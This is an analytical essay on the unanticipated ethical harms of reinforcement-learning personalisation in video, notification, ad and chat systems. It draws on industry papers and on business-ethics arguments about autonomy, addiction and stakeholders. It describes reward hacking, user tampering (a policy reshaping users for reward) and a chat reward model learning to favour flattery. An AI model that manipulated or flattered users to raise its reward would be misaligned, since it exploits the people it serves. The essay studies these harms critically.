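# Finding the unanticipated ethical harms of reinforcement-learning personalisation

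## How reinforcement learning personalises a service, and which harms count as unanticipated

Personalisation means fitting a digital service to the individual who uses it. A video app picks the next clip for each viewer, a phone app sends a message chosen for the phone's owner, and an online shop ranks goods differently for different customers. Engineers once did this by writing rules or by asking people for ratings. Some services now use reinforcement learning (RL), a branch of machine learning in which a system acts repeatedly, receives a numerical reward, and learns to increase the total reward. Engineers choose what the reward measures, such as minutes watched or thumbs-up ratings. The system then learns which clips or messages increase the reward by trial and error on its users.

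The engineers who build a personalisation system know what it is for but not in detail what it will do, and it may hurt people in ways that nobody at the company predicted. Philosophers, computer scientists, outside auditors, regulators and courts have each developed methods for finding such harms. Whether any of these methods works depends on how the system learns and on what counts as an unpredicted harm.

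### A video app as a learning problem

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) explains reinforcement learning with a hypothetical short-video app. A clip starts when the user opens the app, and another follows when the user swipes or reaches the end. Choosing the next clip is the *action*. The *state* is everything that affects what happens next, but the app observes only part of it. It records which clips the user watched or skipped, but not whether the user is lonely or has an exam in the morning. The *policy* is the rule for choosing the next clip based on what the app has observed. The *reward* is the number the app gets back, here the seconds watched.

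An engineer could write the policy by hand, for example by telling the system to show recent clips on the topic this viewer most often watches to the end. But the viewer may get bored of that topic, and will never see others they might have liked. With RL, the engineer specifies only a flexible function from viewing history to next clip, and an algorithm keeps adjusting it in whatever direction increased watching. Working systems are much the same. In *RecoMind*, Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues (2025) describe one they built at Pinterest, the image-sharing company. Its state is a numerical summary of the user's interests, plus the last few items shown and the user's responses to them. Its reward is a weighted sum of the responses it predicts, such as saving an item or hiding it.

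The policy should maximise reward over time and not just on the next clip. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard objective:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … , or in short Σ γᵗrₜ

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Suppose the reward is measured in seconds watched. One clip holds a viewer for 60 seconds, after which the viewer closes the app. Another holds the viewer for 30 seconds, and so does every clip after it. With γ at 0, only the immediate reward counts, so the first clip scores higher, with 60 against 30. With γ at 0.9, the second clip leads to 30 + 27 + 24.3 + …, which totals 300 if the session never ends. The two clips score the same at γ = 0.5.

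A high γ can steer a system away from cheap shocks that drive viewers off. It also puts a value on anything else that keeps them watching later, and the formula has no term for how that came about. A viewer who stays because the clips are good contributes the same seconds as a viewer who stays because a month of clips has changed their tastes. (Researchers who build formal models speak of *user tampering* when a policy learns to change people because changed people yield more reward.)

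Published values of γ mean little without the length of a step. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) sets γ at 0.9 for a music feed in which each step is a track, so a reward ten tracks ahead counts for 35 per cent of its full value. The Chinese shopping site Taobao tried a system for ranking newly listed goods. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes that system as having γ at 0.5 and steps of one day, so a reward a week ahead counts for less than 1 per cent.

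### Bandits, exploration and the source of the data

A *contextual bandit* is a simpler set-up, common in targeted advertising, that looks only one step ahead. The system receives a context, picks an action, collects a reward and starts again. Matveev and colleagues treat it as RL with a session of length one, assuming that the next context does not depend on the last action. Full RL drops that assumption, so unlike a bandit it can give up reward now to bring the user into a state that yields more later.

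In their white paper, Gilbert and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that a bandit algorithm cannot plan, and so cannot plan to manipulate. That reassurance is limited, because if outrage earns the most clicks today, a bandit will serve outrage today and again tomorrow, and the viewer may end up just as angry as if the algorithm had planned it.

Engineers can check which kind of problem they have with a tool in Horizon, the platform on which Facebook built its RL systems. Rawat explains that the tool fits a model to logged data and applies two tests. If nothing in the state helps to predict the next state, the problem is not sequential and ordinary prediction is enough. If no feature of the state both responds to the action and predicts the reward, a bandit is enough.

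Bandits and full RL both need *exploration*, which means showing items not currently thought best in order to learn from the response. The simplest method is the ε-greedy rule. With probability 1 − ε (epsilon) the system shows the item with the highest estimated value, and with probability ε it shows one drawn at random. At ε = 0.05, someone who watches 200 clips a day gets about ten random ones. These let the system discover, for example, that someone who mostly watches football also likes pottery. Ben Ayed and colleagues found the plain rule wasteful in a catalogue of 100 million items, where a random draw is almost always something nobody wants. When their system explores, it draws from the items with the highest estimates. The gains from exploration can be tiny. Rawat reports that at YouTube, training on data that included 5 per cent randomised traffic raised watch time by 0.07 per cent.

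Exploration is also an experiment on whoever receives the random item. Greene, Shmueli and Ray (2023), in *Taking the Person Seriously*, count this among the dangers of RL personalisation, because nobody can predict how it will affect the "unlucky" individuals and groups. Gilbert and colleagues add that technology companies do not have to meet the ethical standards that govern other experiments on human subjects.

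In *online* learning, the system updates itself from its own interactions with users. In *offline* learning, it trains on records from an earlier system, which avoids experimenting on users during training, but the result can become outdated as users change. Companies mix the two. Facebook's notification policy first learned from the logs of the system it replaced, then retrained daily on data it had generated itself. YouTube's policy learned from the choices of other recommenders, with each record weighted to correct for the differences between those recommenders and the new policy. If the old system chose a video 10% of the time and the new policy would choose it 20% of the time, that record counts double.

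### Rankers that learn without planning

Most feeds use a simpler design, which De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) describe in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*. A model predicts how likely a user is to engage with an item in a given context, the service shows the items with the highest scores, and users' reactions become the data for the next round of training. *Adaptive ranker* is a convenient name for such a system. Instagram's main feed is a current example. It scores each candidate item by a weighted sum of engagement predictions, according to *Baseline and Incremental* (2026).

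An adaptive ranker resembles RL in that it acts repeatedly to optimise a number and learns from behaviour it helped to cause. It is not RL in the strict sense, because its training rewards accurate prediction and its score has no term for what happens after the user's next reaction. Engineers can also introduce a longer horizon through the versions they choose to keep. *Baseline and Incremental* judges launches by sessions and daily active users, which it calls core measures of visits and retention. When engineers keep whichever version of a ranker brings people back, their choices over months give weight to later outcomes, much as the discount factor γ does in a formula. Gilbert and colleagues call this "human-driven RL".

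RL personalisation is getting harder to distinguish from other ranking methods, because some rankers now estimate the later effects of a recommendation without being full RL agents. *LIGE-GR* (2026) reports a trial of a ranker with an added estimate of future value on Reels, Instagram's short-video feed. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes rankers at Pinterest that also predict whether an item will lead to a deeper session or a new interest. Pinterest has deployed them in several parts of its service.

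Evidence about rankers is therefore more relevant to some RL harms than to others. A ranker can produce any harm that needs only a loop between what people see and what the system learns, so finding such a harm in a ranker is a reason to expect it in RL. Evidence from rankers is of little help in judging whether RL will cause harms that require a policy that gives up reward now for more later.

### Which companies have described RL in use

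Experts disagree about how common RL is. Greene and colleagues name Facebook, Instagram, Spotify, Amazon, Pinterest and TikTok as companies that use it. De Pasquale and colleagues, writing three years later, call RL recommenders "largely experimental", and Rawat finds that field applications are rare and few have adequate documentation. They disagree partly because some writers count bandits and one-step methods as RL and others don't. The companies' own papers show RL at very large scale in a few places, usually with a shorter time horizon than in the textbook formula.

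YouTube is the best-documented feed. In Rawat's account, the RL policy was one of several systems that selected candidate videos, which a separate model then ranked. The policy counted rewards over 4 to 10 hours. Adjusting it to account for the page showing many videos at once raised watch time by 0.85 per cent and slightly lowered the number of videos viewed. Nobody has shown that planning ahead, rather than better handling of biased logs, produced the gain.

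The Chinese video company Kuaishou has gone further with OneRec, a single generative model aligned by RL. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a trial, on feeds with 400 million daily users, in which the model matched the company's whole multi-stage recommender. By the time of *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), OneRec was serving a quarter of total traffic. The second version scores each video by comparing how long a user played it with how long the same user played earlier videos of similar length. A video in the top quarter of these scores gets a reward of +1, a press of "dislike" gives −1, and everything else gives 0. Time spent rose by 0.467 per cent in the main app and 0.741 per cent in its Lite version. This is RL on live feedback, but the OneRec team concede that fixed rules link short-term to long-term returns and that the model does not optimise long-term value directly.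 Matveev and colleagues make the same criticism of OneRec's earlier reward-model training.

Some RL systems use longer horizons. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes an RL model designed to increase the long-term value of the relationship between a viewer and an author. The model ran for over 20 million users of Kwai's live-streaming feed from July to October 2024, and revenue rose by 38.64 per cent. A similar trial on Kuaishou's short-video feed raised weekly retention by 0.021 per cent, which the paper describes as a large effect for a service of that size. The Pinterest team ran RecoMind on a video streaming platform, where the number of videos watched for more than ten seconds rose by 15.81 per cent.

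Facebook's system is the clearest case for notifications. Its policy chooses whether to send or drop each candidate message, and it replaced an ordinary predictive system for some notifications. *HGenPush* (2026) describes a newer system for video notifications that learns by RL from what people watch after they tap.

In advertising, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ranking Utility Tuning in the Ad Recommender System* (2025) describes an RL policy at Pinterest that sets an ad ranker's weights for each request. The paper acknowledges that RL at web scale adds risk and complexity. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a language model that Facebook's advertising arm trained to write ad text, using rewards derived from clicks. That model learns what draws clicks in general and does not tailor the text to the individual reader.

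RL is a standard part of training chat assistants. Paid annotators rank sample answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and the assistant learns to give answers that this model scores highly. This mostly happens before release. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) trained on a fixed set of real user conversations and left continuous learning from live conversations to future work. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a production service of chat characters, gives one reason for caution. Its team built models to predict whether a user would keep talking or press thumbs-up, but judged them unsuitable as direct RL rewards and now uses them only as extra scores for ranking candidate answers.

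### Proxies and Goodhart's law

That team's problem was a general one. Nobody can measure whether an evening on an app did a person good, so engineers reward a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they care about. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when people use it as a target.

Unanticipated harms can arise because other people adapt to the system. Gilbert and colleagues give the example of video thumbnails that show a celebrity. These may predict clicks well at first, but once a recommender favours them, makers of poor videos add celebrities to their thumbnails too, and the thumbnails become a weaker predictor. Clickbait arose in the same way after social media feeds came to rely on predicted clicks. That required only a ranking system and publishers who adapted to it, not RL.

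The learning algorithm can also find the gap by itself, which engineers call *reward hacking*. The chat characters show how such a gap arises. Users tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries and flattery are common, so a model of thumbs-up behaviour learns to score flattery highly. Users also skip the button when the assistant asks a clarifying question and press it for the final answer, so the same model scores long answers above useful questions. Even if each press is sincere, the timing of the presses skews the model.

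Many systems use engagement as a proxy for satisfaction, and then use a reward model's predictions as a proxy for engagement. Facebook's ad-text reward model picked the better-performing of two texts about 57 per cent of the time on new examples, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. In an industrial trial reported in *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026), a method that optimised for a reward model's predictions changed the main engagement measure by a statistically insignificant 0.09 per cent. A variant that limited its updates to cases where the reward model was reliable raised the measure by 0.43 per cent.

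The OneRec team responded by dropping the reward model from the released version and training on viewing behaviour itself, which they say avoids reward hacking. This removes the reward model as a proxy, but viewing behaviour is still a proxy too, since play time is not the same as satisfaction. The choice of proxy also affected the results. On the main app, training on the reward model raised comments by 15.5 per cent, compared with 0.9 per cent for training on viewing behaviour, which raised time in the app slightly more.

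### What makes a harm unanticipated

The *optimisation target* is the number a system is built to raise. An *unanticipated harm* is a harm that the people who set the target did not predict when they set it, whether or not they could have. A harm can be unanticipated whether or not those people are to blame for it.

Some harms are unforeseeable. Suppose the video app's policy learns to show harmless clips in an order that keeps a few hundred insomniacs awake until dawn. No review of the catalogue or the reward would have revealed that order, and Greene and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to predict which behaviours an adaptive system will acquire. The harm counts as unanticipated. But the more generally we describe harms, the fewer of them seem unforeseeable. Nobody could have predicted that this order of clips would keep these people awake, though someone could have predicted that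 a system that maximises minutes watched would keep some people awake. A designer who argues that the specific harm was unforeseeable is still responsible for the general one.

Other harms are foreseeable, but the designers fail to foresee them. For example, a team might train an assistant directly on thumbs-up ratings without checking when people press the button, and end up with an assistant that flatters its users. The team would have found the problem by spending an afternoon with the logs. This harm also counts as unanticipated, so under this definition a company that never looks for harms will have more unanticipated ones than a company that does. Calling a harm unanticipated is therefore no defence. Whether a careful designer should have predicted it is a separate question, which courts treat as legal foreseeability.

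Designers also foresee and accept some harms. The reward for Facebook's notification policy counts interactions and activity and subtracts a penalty for each message sent. The designers would include that penalty only if they expected messages to have some downside, and its size sets how much weight the downside gets. Irritation from the notifications that are still sent is therefore a real harm, but not an unanticipated one. If the buzzing also distracted drivers, and nobody had thought of that, the resulting crashes would be a separate, unanticipated harm.

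The last case is a harm that the company notices later and does nothing about. In one test, OneRec-V2 handled every request from 1 per cent of traffic. Likes, comments and follows rose, while views of "cold-start" videos, those with little or no viewing history, fell by 44.7 per cent on the main app and 36.7 per cent on Lite. The OneRec team published the figures. Suppose the team had not expected the fall, and Kuaishou had then extended the arrangement to everyone without a remedy. The loss to new creators would have been unanticipated when the test began, but the company would have accepted it by keeping the target after seeing the figures. The harm would no longer count as unanticipated, even if its effect on creators stayed the same. Companies retune their targets constantly, so what they knew at each retuning matters as much as what they knew at launch.

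Software now sets some of the targets, which complicates the question of whose expectations count. When an RL policy adjusts the weights of an ad ranker, as at Pinterest, the expectations that count are those of the people who chose the policy's reward. They are a step further from the user than people who set the weights by hand, and probably less able to predict what any given weight will do.

### Why testing before release misses some harms

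Companies first test a new policy against stored data or a simulator. They then run an A/B test, in which they give the new policy to a small random share of users, keep the rest on the old version, and compare averages. Both stages are good at detecting quick, common effects on a quantity someone has chosen to measure.

A test can end before slow harms appear. The Reels trial compared groups over seven days, and the main OneRec-V2 trial lasted a week. In that time, a habit that takes three months to form, or a shift in someone's opinions over a year, would hardly have begun. The test on Kwai's live-streaming feed ran for four months, which is unusually long, but its purpose was to raise revenue.

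Rare harms barely affect averages. Suppose a service with 400 million daily users puts 5 per cent of them, 20 million people, in a trial. If the new policy seriously harms one in 100,000, it will harm 200 people in the trial, but mean time in the app will not visibly change. To detect the harm, someone would have to count it directly and know how often it happens under the old version. Overuse is even harder to detect, because the people it harms most raise the average time in the app, which the trial counts as a success. *Adaptive Loss Balancing* acknowledges part of the difficulty when it calls for more trials across separate user segments before anyone makes broad claims for its method.

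Simulators also cannot show changes they don't represent. RecoMind's simulated users respond as the existing ranker predicts they would, and the summary of their interests stays fixed for the session. The simulator can therefore show a user reacting to recent clips, but not one whose lasting interests have changed. Reweighting old logs has a similar limit, because it cannot recover how people would have responded to something the earlier system never showed.

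Harms that come from the feedback loop are the hardest to catch early, because a small trial includes little of the loop. The OneRec team measured the loop's effect when it used RL to train one version on data from the older recommender alone and another on data that included OneRec's own recommendations, with about the same number of examples. Compared with the previous version, the first lowered comments on the main app by 5.0 per cent and video views by 0.9 per cent, while the second raised comments by 6.4 per cent and views by 0.7 per cent. Facebook's notification policy likewise showed no benefit at first and improved as it began to learn from its own data. Both changes were improvements by the company's measures, but an early trial would be no better at predicting a change for the worse. Gilbert and colleagues therefore argue that documenting a model once is not enough, and propose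 Reward Reports, which a company updates for as long as the system runs.

The people who make the videos are also part of the feedback loop, but a trial on 1 per cent of viewers gives them no reason to change their videos. They start making what the new policy favours only after its release, when it reaches enough of their audience to justify the effort.

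## Business-ethics analysis of what the system is told to maximise

Ethical analysis can start before a system has any users. The analyst finds out what the system will maximise, what it will record about people and what it can do to them, then works out how someone could be harmed. The video app maximises seconds watched. Tired viewers are slower to swipe a clip away, so they watch for longer, and a policy could learn to favour whatever keeps people up late. Finding out whether this happens, and to how many people, requires data.

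### Five features and the harms they suggest

Greene and colleagues apply this kind of reasoning to RL. They describe five features that they say RL brings to personalisation and link each to ways of wronging people. Most of their examples concern what such systems could do, and few come from a deployed RL system.

One feature is fast, automatic adaptation to each user. The paper describes an advert in which software adjusted the gaze of a model's face in real time to influence where viewers looked and clicked. Few people deliberate about where their eyes go, so an advert that learns from eye movements can influence a purchase without engaging the buyer's judgement. If some groups, such as children or people with little self-control, yield more reward than others, a policy may also learn to exploit them.

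RL also needs a lot of behavioural data. Successive observations of one user are similar, so each adds little, and most of the actions the system tries only show what doesn't work. Old records can be used to train new policies, which gives a company a reason to keep everything. The possible wrong is surveillance, by the company or by a government that obtains the records, and inspecting the feed alone would not reveal it.

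A company whose system explores cannot say beforehand exactly what data it will collect or why, because the policy partly selects its own training data at random. Users therefore consent to something nobody has specified. Chance also spreads bad experiences unevenly among users. Suppose 400 million people each watch 200 clips a day and the system picks 5 per cent of clips at random. The chance that any given five clips in a row are all random is about 1 in 3 million, but across all users this will happen roughly 25,000 times a day.

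The fourth feature is behaviour modification without consent. If clicks earn reward, a policy can learn that certain users click on divisive posts. Those users may grow more polarised and their clicks may become easier to predict, which further raises the policy's reward for showing them the same posts. Greene and colleagues argue that people cannot meaningfully consent to forming a habit they are unaware of.

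The last feature they describe is "pathological behaviour", which covers reward hacking and user tampering. For example, a policy rewarded for engagement might encourage addiction because addicted users engage more.

These features are less specific to RL than the paper suggests. Adaptive rankers also collect large amounts of data and adapt to individuals, and bandit algorithms also explore. Only tampering as a long-term strategy requires a policy that plans ahead. Greene and colleagues also argue that European data-protection law only partly addresses these dangers.

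### The autonomy argument

The paper's central concern is autonomy, the capacity of people to govern their own lives. Its authors draw on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished desires from desires about desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to be rid of the craving. *Reflective endorsement* is a person's approval, on consideration, of a desire or habit they find themselves with, and this smoker's craving fails the test. The argument against RL personalisation has three premises:

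1. Implicit feedback, such as viewing time and scrolling, mostly records impulse and habit.
2. A system that optimises implicit feedback strengthens those impulses and habits.
3. People would not endorse the result on reflection.

If all three are true, the system makes people less autonomous, even if they never complain.

**Does implicit feedback record impulse?** Greene and colleagues liken implicit feedback to an involuntary blink rather than a deliberate wink. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) similarly claims that behavioural signals disproportionately reflect fast, emotional mental processes rather than slow, deliberate ones. *Recommended Selves* (2026) revives the economist Amartya Sen's objection that we cannot infer people's preferences from their choices alone. For example, an app records the same viewing time whether someone is enjoying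 a clip or has put the phone down to answer the door.

*Agentic AI* (2026) recounts, however, that engineers preferred behavioural data because it is plentiful, avoids the ambiguity of rating scales, and reflects what people do instead of what they say. On one account, platforms moved from clicks to watch time because a misleading thumbnail can win a click even when the video is not worth finishing.

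*When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) measures how far behaviour and stated preference diverge among 698 readers of personalised news. For 77 per cent of them, the category they clicked most was among their stated interests, but shuffling the stated interests among readers still gave 62 per cent. The average overlap between stated and clicked categories (the number in both lists divided by the number in either) was 0.23, against 0.16 after shuffling. People click on much that they never said they wanted, but those clicks are not necessarily impulsive. A reader who listed politics and sport may have good reason to click on a story about a flood near their home.

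Some signals are also more deliberate than others. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (2026) notes that watch time depends partly on video length, and cites work that subtracts the seconds people spend before realising they aren't interested. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which people decide rationally whether to engage, but impulse determines how long they stay. If that assumption is right, visits are a better reward than time spent. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) points out that "implicit" can mean unintended or barely noticed, and that the usual division between explicit and implicit signals may miss what users intend. Someone who swipes a clip away to change what the feed shows them, for example, is acting deliberately. Saving an item for later also seems much more deliberate than lingering on it. The premise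 therefore holds for some signals and not others, so an analyst should check each term of the reward separately.

**Does optimising these signals strengthen impulses?** A shop that puts sweets by the till exploits an impulse without necessarily strengthening it. Greene and colleagues rely on conditioning, the process by which repeated rewards turn behaviour into habit. They cite a neuroimaging study of young adults in which personalised TikTok videos activated one brain network more than non-personalised videos did. The study also found that users with less self-control were more susceptible to addictive viewing. Neither finding shows that the feed reduced anyone's self-control, and the comparison between videos cannot separate the effects of RL from those of ordinary ranking.

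Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, identify another gap in the premise. A system has an *incentive* to change people if changing them would increase its reward in training. It may still not act on that incentive if it has too little data or training, or if it settles on a strategy that is good enough but not optimal. The incentive also depends on how much power the system has over people and how far ahead it optimises. A recommender cannot addict anyone in one step, but it might over many. The premise is therefore most plausible for RL with a long horizon. An adaptive ranker will cater to the impulses people already have, but will not necessarily strengthen them.

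People often would not reject the result. The football fan who discovers pottery is probably delighted, and many people who watch rubbish on a Friday night are content to have done so. The premise that people would reject the result is therefore false as a generalisation and has to be argued separately for each habit.

Asking users whether they approve of a system can also mislead, because people adapt to bad circumstances and come to defend them, which Sen called "cheerful endurance". Greene and colleagues imagine users who come to see their addiction in a positive light, and compare this to Stockholm syndrome, in which hostages grow attached to their captors. If that can happen, heavy users could approve of a system because it had changed the standards by which they judge it. But an analyst who dismisses every contented user as a victim of adaptation has made the premise impossible to refute.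 A fairer test would be to describe the likely habit to people who have not yet formed it, ask whether they approve, and compare their answers with those of heavy users and people who have quit. If all three groups approved, that would count against the premise.

### Comparisons with medicine and pollution

Doctors and medical researchers also use RL, for example to find sequences of cancer treatment suited to individual patients. Greene and colleagues contrast this use with a platform's. Medicine exists to promote the patient's health, so a medical reward function would have to include some measure of health, whereas a platform's can reflect only the company's interests. Academic researchers who experiment on people generally need a review board's approval and their subjects' informed consent, but a platform can run an RL system on the public without either.

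Medical ethics also separates therapeutic interventions, which doctors expect to benefit the patient, from non-therapeutic ones, which may not help the patient and may even cause slight harm. Greene and colleagues class random exploration as non-therapeutic, like giving unlucky users sham surgery or sugar pills. They mention a study that altered the News Feeds of more than 680,000 Facebook users to see whether emotions spread between people. The study caused an outcry even though it was a single experiment designed by people, whereas a policy that explores runs trials continually, without anyone designing each one.

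The comparison with sham surgery, which involves cutting into someone, exaggerates the usual risk, since a random clip mostly wastes a few seconds. Exploration can also benefit users, because the system learns what they like. Asking for consent before every random clip would be absurd, but other safeguards from medical trials would transfer well, such as excluding people at special risk, recording adverse events and deciding beforehand when to stop. Applying the first would mean asking whom a random clip could seriously hurt. For example, a random weight-loss video might badly affect someone recovering from an eating disorder, and the company could keep such videos out of the random draw.

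Greene and colleagues draw a second analogy, with environmental justice, which concerns landfills and polluting plants being placed where minority groups live without political power. They suggest that cognitively vulnerable people may be in a similar position online. The analogy is useful because neither pattern requires malice. Landfills go where land is cheap and opposition is weak, and a policy that maximises minutes of use will get them from the users who are easiest to keep online.

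This gives the analyst a reason to ask who suffers the harm as well as how much there is. *Ethics of the Attention Economy* (Bhargava and Velasquez, 2021) cites research finding that teenagers in low-income American communities spend nearly two hours more per day on screens than those in wealthier ones. The figure covers screens in general and could have many causes, so it isn't evidence about RL in particular, but it justifies breaking a company's results down by income and age. Breaking them down by self-control is harder, because people who lack it don't live in one neighbourhood, and a company that tried to identify them would be creating the sort of data that an RL policy could exploit.

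### The attention economy and its critics

Services in the *attention economy* capture people's attention and sell it to advertisers. Bhargava and Velasquez argue that social media companies in this business wrong their users by addicting them. They use a definition of addiction with six signs: the activity dominates the person's thoughts, alters their mood, must increase to have the same effect, causes distress when unavailable, creates conflict, and draws the person back after they try to stop. They take no position on whether companies intend to addict anyone, so their arguments can apply to harms that nobody anticipated.

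The first of Bhargava and Velasquez's three arguments concerns harm. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum lists ten capabilities that a life with dignity requires, and they connect social media addiction with damage to seven of them, including health, clear thinking and relationships with other people. Much of the damage comes from the time an app takes away from sleep, work and friends. They accept that social media has great benefits, but argue that it could deliver most of them without addictive features such as endless scrolling.

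Bhargava and Velasquez's second argument, about insult, is the most relevant to personalisation. Unlike a cigarette, a feed adapts to each user, and the user supplies the data that make it harder to put down. They find this demeaning because it treats the user's interests as if they did not matter. Their third argument is that companies exploit users by profiting from a vulnerability in a way that disrespects them. Hardly anyone can avoid the internet in the way that a recovering gambler can avoid casinos.

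The evidence for harm is weaker than the moral argument. In one cited study, from 2008, compulsive use of chat and messenger programs predicted depressive symptoms six months later, while depressive symptoms did not predict later compulsive use. That order suggests that compulsive use contributed to the symptoms, but the study concerned messaging, not a feed that learns. In another cited study, 80 people answered questions five times a day for two weeks and reported feeling worse after using Facebook more. Neither study isolated the effect of adaptive algorithms, let alone RL.

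White (2024), in *Automated Influence and Value Collapse*, names Bhargava and Velasquez among the many writers who rely on what he calls the control argument. The argument holds that striking stimuli capture attention automatically and unavoidably, that persuasive design uses them to control attention, and that a lasting loss of control is harmful. White rejects the psychology behind this argument because recent research finds that attention also depends on past experience, mood and motivation, so striking stimuli do not fully control it. He adds that targeted advertising mostly fails. About a third of clicks on display ads are fraudulent or accidental, and a 2013 study of over a million customers found that online ads had little or no effect on people between 20 and 40.

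White is right that "hijacked" is a poor description of someone scrolling through a feed, but his evidence does less to weaken the case against RL. Selling someone shoes is harder than getting them to watch one more clip, so the weak effect of adverts does not show that feeds have a weak effect too. If attention depends on a person's history and mood, a policy that learns from that history has more useful information. The insult argument also still holds, because it concerns how a company treats people, whether or not they lose control. White's own explanation of the harm builds on C. Thi Nguyen's work on how people come to replace richer values with simplified ones, such as a count of likes. An investigator who took this explanation seriously would study what users care about as well as how long they stay.

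Bhargava and Velasquez also show how to interpret a system's target by looking at the company's business model. A service that sells adverts earns more the longer each user stays. A subscription service is paid the same whether a customer watches for one hour or fifty, and may even save money on those who watch less. But it needs customers to renew, so it has an incentive to maximise retention.

### Who has a term in the reward

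Stakeholder theory is the view that managers owe consideration to everyone their company affects. The economist Milton Friedman popularised the rival view that the social responsibility of business is to increase its profits. Engineers use the word "stakeholder" more narrowly, to mean the parties who receive benefits from a recommender. Greene and colleagues name users, owners and third parties such as advertisers, and note that a reward function can combine all their interests.

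An analyst can therefore write two lists, one of everybody the system affects and one of everybody whose interests appear in the reward. The people to worry about are those on only the first list. In testing, Kuaishou's OneRec-V2 took many views away from little-known videos, and its reward has no term for creators who have yet to find an audience. Comparing the two lists would have given someone a reason to check on new creators before the test began.

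Adding a term for each group only partly solves the problem. Each term will be a proxy, which usually differs from the actual goal, and Greene and colleagues warn that safe reward functions may become harder to specify as they include more interests. Stakeholder theory also provides no rule for weighing a new creator's audience against a viewer's time.

### A worked example: "maximise 30-day retention"

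Suppose the video app stops rewarding the policy for seconds watched and instead gives it 1 point for each user who opens the app 30 days from today. This looks like an improvement, because returning seems more deliberate than lingering. But the new target also requires a long horizon, which gives the policy a month in which to change people. With steps of one day, a discount factor of 0.9 would reduce a reward 30 days away to 4 per cent of its value, so the engineers would need something like 0.99, which keeps 74 per cent.

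**A Kantian analysis** starts from Immanuel Kant's principle that we must never treat people merely as means. The company should examine how the policy brings people back, and ask whether each tactic would still work if users knew about it. A reminder that a favourite creator has posted easily passes this test, but a notification timed for 11.40 p.m. because this user tends to give in then probably does not. The company should look for messages that cluster around moments when people have tried to stop, and for devices such as Snapchat's "snapstreaks", which count the consecutive days two friends have exchanged pictures and pressure teenagers to keep going.

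It should also look at people who tried to leave. Bhargava and Velasquez reported that deleting a Facebook account took 30 days and that logging in during that time cancelled the deletion. Under a similar rule, our app's policy would earn a full point when someone who had asked to leave opened the app by mistake. Returns by people who have asked to leave should be counted separately.

**A welfare analysis** assesses whether people who return are better off for it. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, propose two criteria for recommending outings, which they tested on simulated travellers. They define the net utility of an activity, U, as its benefit minus its costs, plus a random term. A recommendation passes the first criterion if the probability that U is at least zero exceeds a chosen threshold. It passes the second if the user's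 expected regret is small, where regret is the utility of the best available alternative minus U.

Both criteria apply to the app. Suppose an evening of clips gives a viewer 5 units of enjoyment but takes away 3 through lost sleep, while phoning a friend would have given a net 4. The evening meets the first criterion, with a net utility of 2, but involves a regret of 2. A company relying on retention data would count this viewer as satisfied. It should therefore look for returning users who sleep less, see fewer friends or wish they had stayed away, and try to find out how people fare after they quit. It should count gains too, since someone who returns each day to a support group may be much better off.

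It is hard to know what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues point out that comparing people with their earlier selves doesn't work, because people change anyway, often for the better. The regret formula compares the app with the best thing a person could have done, but many people would have spent the evening on a different app.

**A stakeholder analysis** directs the company to people other than the users whose return the system is rewarded for. If recommending familiar creators is the most reliable way to bring viewers back, new creators may lose their audience, so the company should track how views divide between the two groups. It should also talk to users' parents and partners, who are affected by a user's habit without sharing it. People who have never installed the app can also be harmed, for instance if the system promotes rumours about them because those rumours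 bring users back. Advertisers may find that users who return out of habit pay less attention to everything on the screen, including adverts.

The three analyses can disagree. If the policy learns to show anxious users calming clips before bed without telling them, and they sleep better and come back, a welfare analyst would approve. A Kantian would still object to the secrecy, though a short notice with an off switch might resolve the objection.

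### Gains, paternalism and missing probabilities

Defenders of personalisation can point to a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, reported by Uğurel and Yabe, in which personalised rankings produced substantial gains for consumers compared with a uniform list of bestsellers, though some consumers gained much more than others. The model in *Impact of Rankings and Personalized Recommendations in Marketplaces* (2025) helps to explain when such gains arise. When supply is limited in the model, a public ranking cannot raise average welfare because everyone competes for the same few items, but personal recommendations can raise it by sending people to different items that suit them. When any number of people can use the same item, as with a video, the model implies that a public ranking already captures most of the gain unless tastes differ a great deal.

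In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that training chat assistants on averaged preferences fails minorities. If 60 per cent of annotators like blunt answers, the 40 per cent who want caveats get a worse assistant. Personalised models scored 15 to 30 per cent better than others on the LaMP benchmark, which is evidence that they perform its tasks better but not that they improve users' lives. Gârbacea accepts that personalisation brings risks of manipulation and filter bubbles but considers them manageable.

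These gains are a difficulty for critics. Bhargava and Velasquez can argue that social media would be just as useful without streaks or endless scrolling, but this argument does not extend to learning from users, because the system learns of a user's taste for pottery and weakness for late-night clips through the same process. To avoid exploiting such weaknesses, a company would have to restrict what the system learns from or what it may do, and accept losing some of the benefit.

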